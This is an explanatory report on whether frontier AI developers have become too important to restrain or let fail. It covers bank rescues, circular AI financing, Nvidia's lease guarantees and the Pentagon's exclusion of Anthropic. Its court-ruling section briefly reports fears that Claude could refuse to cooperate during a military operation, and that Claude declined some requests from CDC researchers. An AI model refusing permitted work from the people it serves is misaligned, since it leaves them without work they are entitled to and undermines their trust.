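# Are frontier AI developers too strategically important to restrain or let fail?

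## Too big to fail and national champions explained

In November 2025 the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that the US government might "backstop" the company's investments in data centres, but withdrew the word the same day. Newspapers had already begun to ask whether a company that trains AI models could become too big to fail, as large banks had been in 2008, and the remark made the question more pressing.

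"Too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would do so much harm to others that people expect the government to prevent it. This report is about frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government can protect such a company by providing money when the company runs out, or by declining to make or enforce rules against it. In public debate, people often use "too big to fail" for both.

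### Why governments rescue banks

Omarova's *The "Too Big to Fail" Problem* says the label became famous in 1984, during the crisis at Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. Bernanke (2010), who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, during the 2008 crisis, defined a too-big-to-fail firm as one whose size, complexity, connections to other firms and critical functions together mean that its sudden liquidation would badly damage the rest of the economy. A definition from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also lists a lack of substitutes, as quoted by the Federalist Society.

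Banks are vulnerable to runs because they borrow for short periods, often overnight, and lend for years, so they can never repay all their lenders at once. A lender who hears a rumour about a bank finds it easier to withdraw than to investigate. Even a lender who knows the rumour is false has reason to leave early, because few institutions stay solvent when forced to sell assets quickly. Bernanke cites IKB, a medium-sized German bank that needed support in July 2007 after an investment vehicle it sponsored could no longer renew its short-term borrowing. None of the vehicle's securities was in default, but the US market for that kind of borrowing still shrank by almost $200 billion in August.

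A bank also has little of its owners' money to absorb losses. If its assets are worth L times its equity, a fall of 1/L in their value leaves the owners with nothing. According to the economist Gary Smith, quoted in Mind Matters, that ratio was above 10 at commercial banks in 2008 and between 30 and 40 at investment banks. At a ratio of 40, a 2.5 percent fall in the value of the assets wipes out the equity. When a bank fails, other banks lose what it owed them, its forced sales push down the price of assets they hold, and lenders grow wary of similar firms. Bernanke judged that losses on subprime mortgages were too small on their own to explain the crisis, and that this kind of contagion caused most of the damage. American Action Forum's *Thoughts on TBTF* (2013) suggests that some banks are really "too big to fail quickly", because great companies decline all the time and the danger comes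 from a rapid failure.

The bank's customers still need its services. A business whose bank closes on Friday has wages to pay on Monday, and it cannot arrange new accounts and credit lines over a weekend. Officials facing such a failure usually find a buyer for the bank, lend to it or put in public capital, and each of these spares at least some creditors a loss. Bernanke insists that they do so because a disorderly failure would cost more than a rescue, not because they are fond of the bank.

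A government cannot credibly promise not to rescue a company, because the same comparison of costs will make rescue look cheaper once a crisis arrives. Economists call this a commitment problem. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, Switzerland had a legal procedure for winding down a large bank. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts Forever* recounts that the government instead arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS, guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central-bank support and covered up to 9 billion francs of losses. The finance minister said that winding the bank down was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

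### Guarantees, hazards and champions

A firm has an implicit guarantee when lenders and investors believe that the state will cover its losses, even though no law or contract says so. Before 2008, investors lent cheaply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, although the government had never formally guaranteed their bonds. This belief works as a subsidy because it lets the firm borrow at a lower interest rate than its risks justify, but the subsidy does not appear in any budget. *Too big to fail*, in the CORE Econ textbook, notes that nobody can observe such a subsidy directly.

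Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. CORE Econ gives the example of a homeowner who takes fewer precautions against fire once the house is insured. When the expected help is government disaster aid, this is called charity hazard. For example, a family on a flood plain may skip insurance because it counts on relief money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats the rescue of too-big-to-fail firms as one form of it, and observes that governments seldom charge for the protection they provide.

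Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to make or enforce a rule that it has the power and grounds to apply. In the 1980s, for instance, US regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. In the textbook case, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, and critics later accused it of shielding them from competition. Forbearance does not prove capture, since an independent regulator may hold back because it expects enforcement to do the public more harm than good.

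A national champion is a private or part-public company that a government favours because it sees the company's success as a national interest. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* gives the British East India Company as an example. When the company's finances and its rule in Bengal went wrong in the 1770s, Britain responded with subsidies and protective laws, because the empire would also have lost much of its capacity for overseas trade and administration if the company had collapsed. A November 2025 Wall Street Journal column, reprinted by Magzter, drew a similar connection for OpenAI, whose valuation had reached $500 billion just as the Trump administration adopted a policy of "picking champions".

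### Rescue and leniency

"Too big to fail" is a claim about how much money creditors and owners would lose and who would pay instead. "Too important to restrain" is a claim about rules that a government does not make or does not enforce. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, conflated the two in November 2026, after President Trump pressed the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive during a scandal that raised questions about export violations. Reich called the company and its chief executive "too big to fail", according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), although the Treasury had paid no creditor. His complaint was that rules and accountability had been abandoned.

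A firm can have either protection without the other. In 2009 the US government rescued General Motors with public money, but it also pushed out the chief executive, let the old shareholders lose their investment and, in the same months, announced stricter fuel-economy rules for all carmakers. The opposite combination appeared in November 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for any AI company but said the government aimed to make permitting and power generation easier, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). Easier permits are a mild kind of leniency, but even a company that is lightly regulated could still go bankrupt.

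Relaxing a rule can work like a rescue when it saves a firm money it needs to survive. The law professor Cheryl Block called this a covert bailout, while an overt one uses cash or credit guarantees. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply her distinction to the AI policy of 2026. One of their examples is a White House request that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Such limits would shift losses from companies to victims, as a rescue shifts them to taxpayers, and give companies less reason to prevent incidents. The article is a polemic, and it stretches "bailout" to cover help for companies in no danger of failing. A narrower test is whether the company would fail without the relief.

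A company can also use the expectation of rescue to get leniency. Leicht doubts that OpenAI wants an actual bailout, which might not restore the trust of investors or the public. He thinks the company gains more from the impression that it could not be allowed to fail, because this makes it politically harder to withdraw support on data-centre permits or copyright.

### From importance to harm

The worry is that when a company becomes important to the economy or to national defence, its lenders, managers or regulators will change their behaviour because they expect the state to protect it. If something then went wrong, the damage would be greater than it would otherwise have been.

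Bernanke explains that creditors who expect a bank to be rescued ask for less compensation for risk and monitor the bank less, so the bank takes more risk and a crisis becomes more likely and more severe. He had little doubt that this had happened before 2008, and named Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as prominent cases. He also found poor risk management at many lenders far too small to expect a rescue, so expected rescues explain only part of the bad lending.

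The chain can reinforce itself, because a bank that becomes larger and more entangled with others strengthens its own guarantee. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, alleged in a November 2025 letter that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy. She cited its debt-financed deals and its requests for tax credits and loan guarantees, but an ambitious company might pursue these without any such plan.

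For an AI developer, the change could begin with the managers instead. If they expect regulators to look away, or the public to pay for the clean-up, they have less reason to fund safety testing or delay a release. Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI: a possible disaster large enough to force an emergency response, and an industry that the government considers too critical to abandon. He thinks the first is met until experts can rule out catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons attacks, and the second is increasingly likely to be. The government could provide emergency services, relief for victims, or favourable loans and contracts that help the company recover faster. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has a professional interest in identifying this problem.

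He also gives a reason for doubt. A serious accident might bring a regulatory crackdown instead of a bailout, and a developer that fears a crackdown has a reason to be careful. A rescue can also go badly for a company's managers and shareholders, as it did at General Motors.

### How far an AI developer resembles a bank

| Feature | Large bank | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Funding that can leave at once | Deposits and overnight loans | No insured deposits and no overnight run |
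| Main promises to others | Debts to depositors and other lenders | Large commitments to buy chips and computing |
| Substitutes for its services | Few at short notice | Several rival models |
| Assets after failure | Loans and securities that lose value in forced sales | Chips and data centres that others can use, at a lower price |
| Procedure for failure | A special wind-down regime | Ordinary bankruptcy |

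Developers also differ in how they fund AI. Google and Meta can pay for it largely out of advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on outside investors. Those investors cannot pull their money out overnight, but they can refuse to put in more. A company that spends more than it earns would then run short of money over months, so it would have time to arrange a sale or restructuring, time that a failing bank would not have.

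Purchase commitments are the closest parallel to a bank's debts. By late 2025 OpenAI had promised more than $1 trillion in spending, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, and even a suggestion that Oracle might finish some of its data centres late moved technology shares. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser who now works at the investment firm PGIM, described to Axios how a failure might spread. Rivals buy chips partly for fear of being left behind, so trouble at OpenAI would weaken demand, and both the chips and the loans they secure would lose value. Still, Singh expected no government backstop. Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important* reports that Eisman, an investor, said on a podcast that he thought the US economy would enter a recession immediately if OpenAI went bankrupt.

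However, a cancelled order does less immediate damage than a frozen deposit. Leicht points out that much of the promised money is for data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped. Suppliers who lose those orders lose future income, and they face insolvency mainly if they have borrowed against it. Smith argued in November 2025 that most large technology companies had little or no leverage and would survive a default by OpenAI. That argument does not extend to specialist suppliers such as CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs. In an opinion column from a year later, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz puts CoreWeave's debt at about $50 billion.

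Sacks rejected a bailout because the United States had at least five major developers, and "if one fails, others will take its place." Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, goes further and sees no parallel with banks, since failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Both arguments are good answers to the fear of losing the service, but they do not settle whether one developer's failure would spread financially to the others, because they all depend on the confidence of the same investors. Leicht accepts that America does not need OpenAI in particular, but finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive its collapse. If he is right, any implicit guarantee covers the sector more than the company.

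The comparison with banks is least useful for understanding harm that a company causes while it is solvent. A bank endangers the wider economy mainly by failing, but an AI developer can injure people even in a profitable year, if its model helps someone attack a power grid or acts outside its operators' control. A government may have declined to restrain the developer even if it never considered a rescue.

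## How AI data centres are financed and who would bear the losses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computers on which they train and run their models. Other companies borrow heavily to build the data centres that house those computers, and they count on the developers' rent to repay their lenders. If a developer stopped paying, the first losses would fall on the data centres' owners and their lenders. The case for a rescue would depend on how far the losses spread beyond them.

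### The path of a dollar

In a simplified example, a developer agrees to rent a data centre whose owner borrows 80 cents of each dollar it costs and puts in the other 20 cents itself. The owner spends 60 cents of that dollar on chips and 40 cents on land, buildings and power equipment, though actual proportions differ from deal to deal. The chipmaker, usually Nvidia, is paid when it sells the chips, but the lender has to wait years to be repaid out of the developer's rent. The developer pays that rent from what its customers spend and, while its costs exceed its income, from money that new investors put in. The lender therefore relies on investors' confidence in the developer, which is a different company from the one it lent to.

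How much this matters depends on who owns the data centre. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, borrow on the strength of their whole business, so they can repay lenders from software or advertising sales even if a data centre stands empty. They now issue 10 percent of the world's new investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively unlikely to default, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Their main businesses still earn a great deal, but their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is falling fast, as Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* explains, and they need debt to keep building at this pace.

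Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, have no advertising business to help repay their debts, so their lenders want security. In a chip-backed loan, the borrower pledges the chips and usually the customer contract that will pay for them. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023 from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone. Typically a separate company owns the chips and collects the rent, and the lenders take their instalments before the neocloud receives anything. If the payments stop, the lenders can seize the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else.

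Chips are poor security for a long loan because each new generation makes the last one less valuable. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, claimed in August 2026 that its newest platform produces text at one thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous one, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2* reports. Suppliers tend to quote their best case, but even a much smaller gain would lower the rent on older chips. Lenders therefore care more about the customer's contract than about the chips. Many contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. Lenders have traditionally wanted a single customer to commit to most of a data centre's capacity before financing it.

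In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a chip maker might buy $10 billion of shares in a developer that has agreed to order $40 billion of chips, and the developer could then pay for its first orders with the chip maker's money. The sales are real, but outsiders can infer less from them about how much computing the developer's own customers will pay for. Such deals can make ordinary business sense, because a supplier may understand its customer's prospects better than a bank does, and makers of aircraft and telephone equipment have long helped finance their customers' purchases. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that she expected excellent returns from the company's investments in its partners and that "our risk is limited", according to Fortune (2026).

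### The IMF's count of circular deals

In October 2026, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff tried to measure these arrangements by reviewing 14 deals that companies had disclosed since 2023. The deals totalled about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to two IMF officials in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). Hyperscalers led the equity investments in financially weaker AI companies, which promised to buy cloud services or chips in return. These promised purchases came to nearly five dollars for every dollar of equity.

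Adding the three totals together would be misleading. Shares can lose all their value without anyone defaulting, but a borrower that cannot repay its debt defaults. Nobody has yet received the $1.4 trillion, and only part of it would be profit. The 14 deals also do not cover every such arrangement. The companies that received the investments owe about $320 billion of the debt. Financial Express notes that this includes debt guaranteed by investors and obligations that do not appear on a company's main balance sheet, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how much such a company owes.

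A handful of recipients account for most of the financing and most of the promises. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investor's different claims on a company lose value at the same time. An investor might own shares in a developer, guarantee some of its debt and expect years of orders from it. If the developer got into trouble, the investor would lose on all three. Jason Wu of the IMF called this a "triple whammy" at a press briefing (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). The IMF considered the investors in these deals generally sound, so they could probably absorb a large loss. It thought neoclouds and similar firms might be more vulnerable because they carry more debt and earn less.

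### Nvidia's guarantees and OpenAI's lease

A supplier can also help a customer without handing over cash, by guaranteeing what the customer owes. Nvidia's largest guarantee covers the best documented of OpenAI's commitments, the lease of a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which SoftBank and OpenAI have invested in, will own the buildings. An OpenAI affiliate will rent 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity there, which needs about as much electricity as four large nuclear reactors produce. The leases run for 20 years, and the campus will house only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, according to Nvidia commentary quoted by Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

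In August 2026 Nvidia promised to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI became insolvent and defaulted on a lease, or otherwise failed to pay. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the terms from Nvidia's regulatory filing. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, each lease has a guaranteed minimum value, which reflects the cost of the data centre, its power and its transmission lines. If OpenAI defaults, the landlord re-lets or sells the building, and Nvidia covers any shortfall below that value. For example, if the guaranteed value were $12 billion and the landlord recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $5 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays, but could hardly do so if it were insolvent.

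Lenders could wait a long time for payment under Nvidia's guarantees. In *Who Pays First*, Perera (2026), an independent writer who worked through the filings, points out that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is complete. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in the financial year that begins at the end of January 2028. A construction lender has no claim under these guarantees if the project fails before the building is complete. After a default, the tenant would have time to remedy it and Nvidia would have time to check the claim. Perera also found a clause that lets the landlord sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, which could leave the buyer and the buyer's bank with a failed tenant and no guarantee. None of the filings shows that a landlord has used the clause, and by mid-November 2026 Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees.

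Nvidia also supports neoclouds by promising to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if other customers do not. This assures lenders that the data centre will earn a minimum income, and in return Nvidia takes a share of the rent above that minimum. Kress told analysts that "we get paid twice", once for the chips and again out of the rent. She also stressed that Nvidia makes no loans and that independent lenders assess every deal on its merits. Still, lenders who can rely on Nvidia's promise have less reason to scrutinise the neocloud, much as they would with an implicit guarantee, although Nvidia's promise is written and limited in amount.

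By November 2026 Nvidia had given $118 billion of guarantees and made a further $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. A month earlier, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which used a wider count, compared the company to a central bank for the firms that buy its chips. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after tax in the quarter to late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so two such quarters would cover all the guarantees. However, OpenAI would be most likely to default when other customers were also buying fewer chips, and Nvidia's profits would then be much lower.

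### When a developer halves its payments

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. The owner puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 8 percent interest, repaying it in equal instalments that total about $2 billion a year for five years. A developer has promised rent of $3 billion a year, and running the data centre costs $0.5 billion a year, which leaves the owner about $0.5 billion a year after loan repayments. Suppose also that the owner has no other income and that the whole site is worth nothing after five years. The assumption about the site's value is pessimistic for the buildings, but less so for the chips.

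In the first year the developer runs short of money. It gives up half of the capacity and halves its rent to $1.5 billion. After running costs, the owner has $1 billion left to pay a $2 billion instalment, so it defaults. The lenders take over the income, and their loss depends on whether anyone else will rent the computers the developer gave up. If no one does, the income stays at $1 billion a year. At 8 percent interest, five annual payments of that size are worth about $4 billion today (3.99 times one payment), so the $8 billion loan is worth about half its original value.

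| What happens | Total rent per year | Lenders receive per year | Value of the loan | Lenders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in full | $3 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | None |
| Payments halve, freed capacity stays empty | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Payments halve, owner re-lets at half the old price | $2.25 billion | $1.75 billion | $7 billion | $1 billion |
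| Payments halve, owner re-lets at two-thirds of the old price | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | None |

In all three cases where the developer cuts its payments, the owner loses its $2 billion. The lenders lose nothing as long as someone will rent the freed capacity for two-thirds of the old price. If the developer has failed because its customers moved to a rival, the rival may well want the computers. Kress similarly said that AI developers would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, and that if a developer changed its plans, other customers could use the same equipment. But if people want less AI than the industry expected, every owner will be looking for tenants at once, and rents could fall far below two-thirds of the old price.

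A guarantee moves some of the loss to the guarantor. Suppose the chip supplier had guaranteed the owner a minimum income of $2.25 billion a year. If the freed capacity stayed empty, the supplier would pay $0.75 billion a year, worth about $3 billion in total, and the lenders would lose $1 billion instead of $4 billion. The supplier would keep the $6 billion it received for the chips, although any shares it owns in the developer would fall in value.

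The supplier would also lose future sales. If the developer cancelled a second data centre of the same size, the supplier would lose a $6 billion order. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, that would reduce gross profit by $4.5 billion. The supplier may also have ordered parts for chips that it can no longer sell. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026. The increase in the last three months was mostly for memory chips. Nvidia would have to pay for those parts or renegotiate with its suppliers.

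### Falling share prices and failing credit

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, told Reuters that the AI boom was funded more by equity than by borrowing. A fall in AI shares therefore need not spread through the financial system, he reasoned, because shareholders who lose money do not usually default on anyone. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, contrasts this view with the IMF's later warnings. In its October 2025 stability report, the IMF raised the possibility that households would spend less if their portfolios shrank. By April 2026 it had noticed that some AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing, but thought that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". Six months later it named an AI correction as one of the three main risks to financial stability.

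Borrowing is the main reason for the change. In the 14 deals the IMF reviewed, debt is more than twice equity, so Gourinchas's description no longer fits that part of the industry. It may still fit much of the rest, because hyperscalers continue to pay for a large share of their construction out of profits.

The IMF considers a problem systemic when it disrupts lending and other important financial services badly enough to harm the economy, according to Bentzien's *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (2026). Falling share prices do not necessarily cause such disruption. In an IMF scenario in which AI investment reverses, global output is up to 0.4 percent lower by 2028, investment 1.3 percent lower and consumption 0.6 percent lower. Many people would notice such a slowdown, but it is much milder than a banking crisis. The IMF warned that debt in the industry could make the shock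 worse, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*.

Investors who buy shares with borrowed money can spread losses. When the shares fall, their lenders demand more collateral, and the investors have to sell, which pushes prices down further. The IMF gives the example of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large, concentrated bets on AI, where this happened in July 2026. Since 2024, hedge funds' share positions and loans against shares have together grown from 10 to about 15 percent of the advanced economies' annual output, although only part of this is related to AI. Forced sales become a credit problem if the lenders lose so much that they stop lending to other customers.

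The IMF tested whether banks would reach that point in a scenario that combined an AI correction with higher energy prices, inflation and bond yields. Banks' core capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, fell by about 1.5 percentage points to around 11.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and Vamvakidis and Wu conclude that banks as a whole remain resilient. But banks holding 22 percent of the world's banking assets ended below regulatory limits, up from 18 percent in the previous year's test. Because the scenario combines so many shocks, the result does not show how much of the weakness comes from AI.

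Some of the danger also lies outside the banks. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, have promised some borrowers more money on demand. In a crisis, many borrowers would draw on these promises at once, just as the funds ran short of cash. Pension funds and insurers have bought more assets that they could not sell quickly, and banks are more closely linked to all these institutions than before. A test of the banks' own capital may therefore miss part of the damage.

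In late 2026 the AI industry seemed to depend on continued support, but it had not set off a credit crisis. In October the IMF still described markets as resilient. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive had raised doubts about whether the company would keep backing AI infrastructure, and in November Kress said that it would, though selectively. Shares in three neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, rose by 9 percent or more overnight. Investors evidently thought these companies were worth much less without Nvidia's backing.

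On this evidence, the failure of one developer would ruin some data-centre owners and cost their lenders a lot of money, but banks would probably go on lending. Several developers cutting back at once while interest rates were rising would be much more dangerous. Owners could not find new tenants, Nvidia might have to pay out on its guarantees while its sales were falling, and hyperscalers would pay more to borrow. Neoclouds and private lenders would probably need help first, and a government could keep credit flowing to them while letting the developers fail.

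## Government dependence on a few AI companies

A government that let a frontier AI developer fail might lose tools that its soldiers and officials use every day. This dependence could also make it reluctant to punish a developer. US officials have recently considered cutting off two technology companies the military relied on, SpaceX in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. They reportedly found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel, but the Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's products.

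### How an agency becomes dependent

A customer depends on a supplier when the cost of leaving, which economists call a switching cost, is high. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for an AI model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost $4 million in new software, testing and training, and another $2 million in lost work. The current supplier could then charge up to $6 million extra over the next contract before the agency would save money by leaving. It could also charge less than that and insist on contract terms the agency dislikes.

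AI models are harder to replace than they look. A program that sends text to one model can send it to another, but engineers must redo much of the work of writing instructions that suit the model, connecting it to databases and testing its answers on the agency's own tasks. The US military's best-known example is Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the data company Palantir operates. Anthropic's model, Claude, ran inside it. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

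Security rules add to the delay. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. A rival without a clearance would need similar vetting, however good its model was.

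Staff also come to depend on AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one US official requires his team to run every piece of work through AI before showing it to him. Another pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government platform's restrictions more than its models, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better Claude is.

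Some agencies can drop an AI supplier much faster than others. After President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within about a week, but the Defense Department took more than seven months.

### What the government buys

Military spending on frontier models is small by the Pentagon's standards. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, and that summer it signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for up to the same amount each. The four agreements total at most $800 million, about 0.1% of one year's defence budget, and actual spending may be lower. The department also pays for models indirectly, through contractors such as Palantir that build them into their products. Intelligence agencies have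 used Claude since 2024, but their contracts are largely secret.

Civilian agencies at first paid almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced introductory offers of $1 or less per agency from the same four developers. A developer loses money at that price, but it gains users who may find it inconvenient to leave when the offer ends. By February 2026 Claude was in use at departments including State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs.

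The military added AI suppliers during 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs defence research, told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". It now has contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others. Maven users have worked with newer versions of ChatGPT and with xAI's Grok, and both have been added to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work.

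### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

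On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. The second threat implied that the country could not do without Claude, even though the first implied that Claude was dangerous.

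Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the military and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

That second order gave the government most of its power over the company. Losing a contract worth at most $200 million would have done Anthropic modest harm. But the company told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, if the restrictions stood in full. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about the relationship. The revenue figures are the company's own estimates, and it had reason to stress the harm in its lawsuit, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun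 to look for alternatives.

Anthropic had little to threaten in return. Once it has delivered a model to the military's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down, or see how the military uses it. Its restrictions on use existed only in the contract. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude while it prepared a replacement, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

Replacing Claude still took longer than Hegseth had planned. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after his order, and staff kept using Claude to analyse intelligence and support operations there. On 10 September Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC in early October that Claude had still been widely used the week before. On 5 October, more than five weeks after the original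 deadline, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It did not explain the delay, so the technical difficulty of switching may explain only part of it.

The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed its chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, while officials were removing Claude, Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos, a newer model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using it soon afterwards.

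### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

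The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the second designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required proof of malicious intent under this law too.

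Under the majority's reasoning, the government's dependence on a supplier can count against that supplier. When an operation relies more heavily on a model, a refusal could do more harm, so the government has stronger grounds for removing the model.

The evidence of past refusals was thin. Claude had declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a planned operation. In the California case, neither side disputed that the company's chief executive had told the department, before the designation, that he had no objection.

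The ruling could affect other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a risk. The law firm advises government contractors, so it has an interest in publicizing such risks. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described Anthropic's potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges who give national security that much weight are unlikely to protect a company merely because the military finds it useful.

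Neither ruling has settled the dispute. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from defence contracts, but the California ruling blocks Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

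### The review of SpaceX's contracts

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was much harder to replace. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, but withdrew the threat within hours. Dragon was the only American craft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, because Boeing's capsule had serious faults on its first crewed flight.

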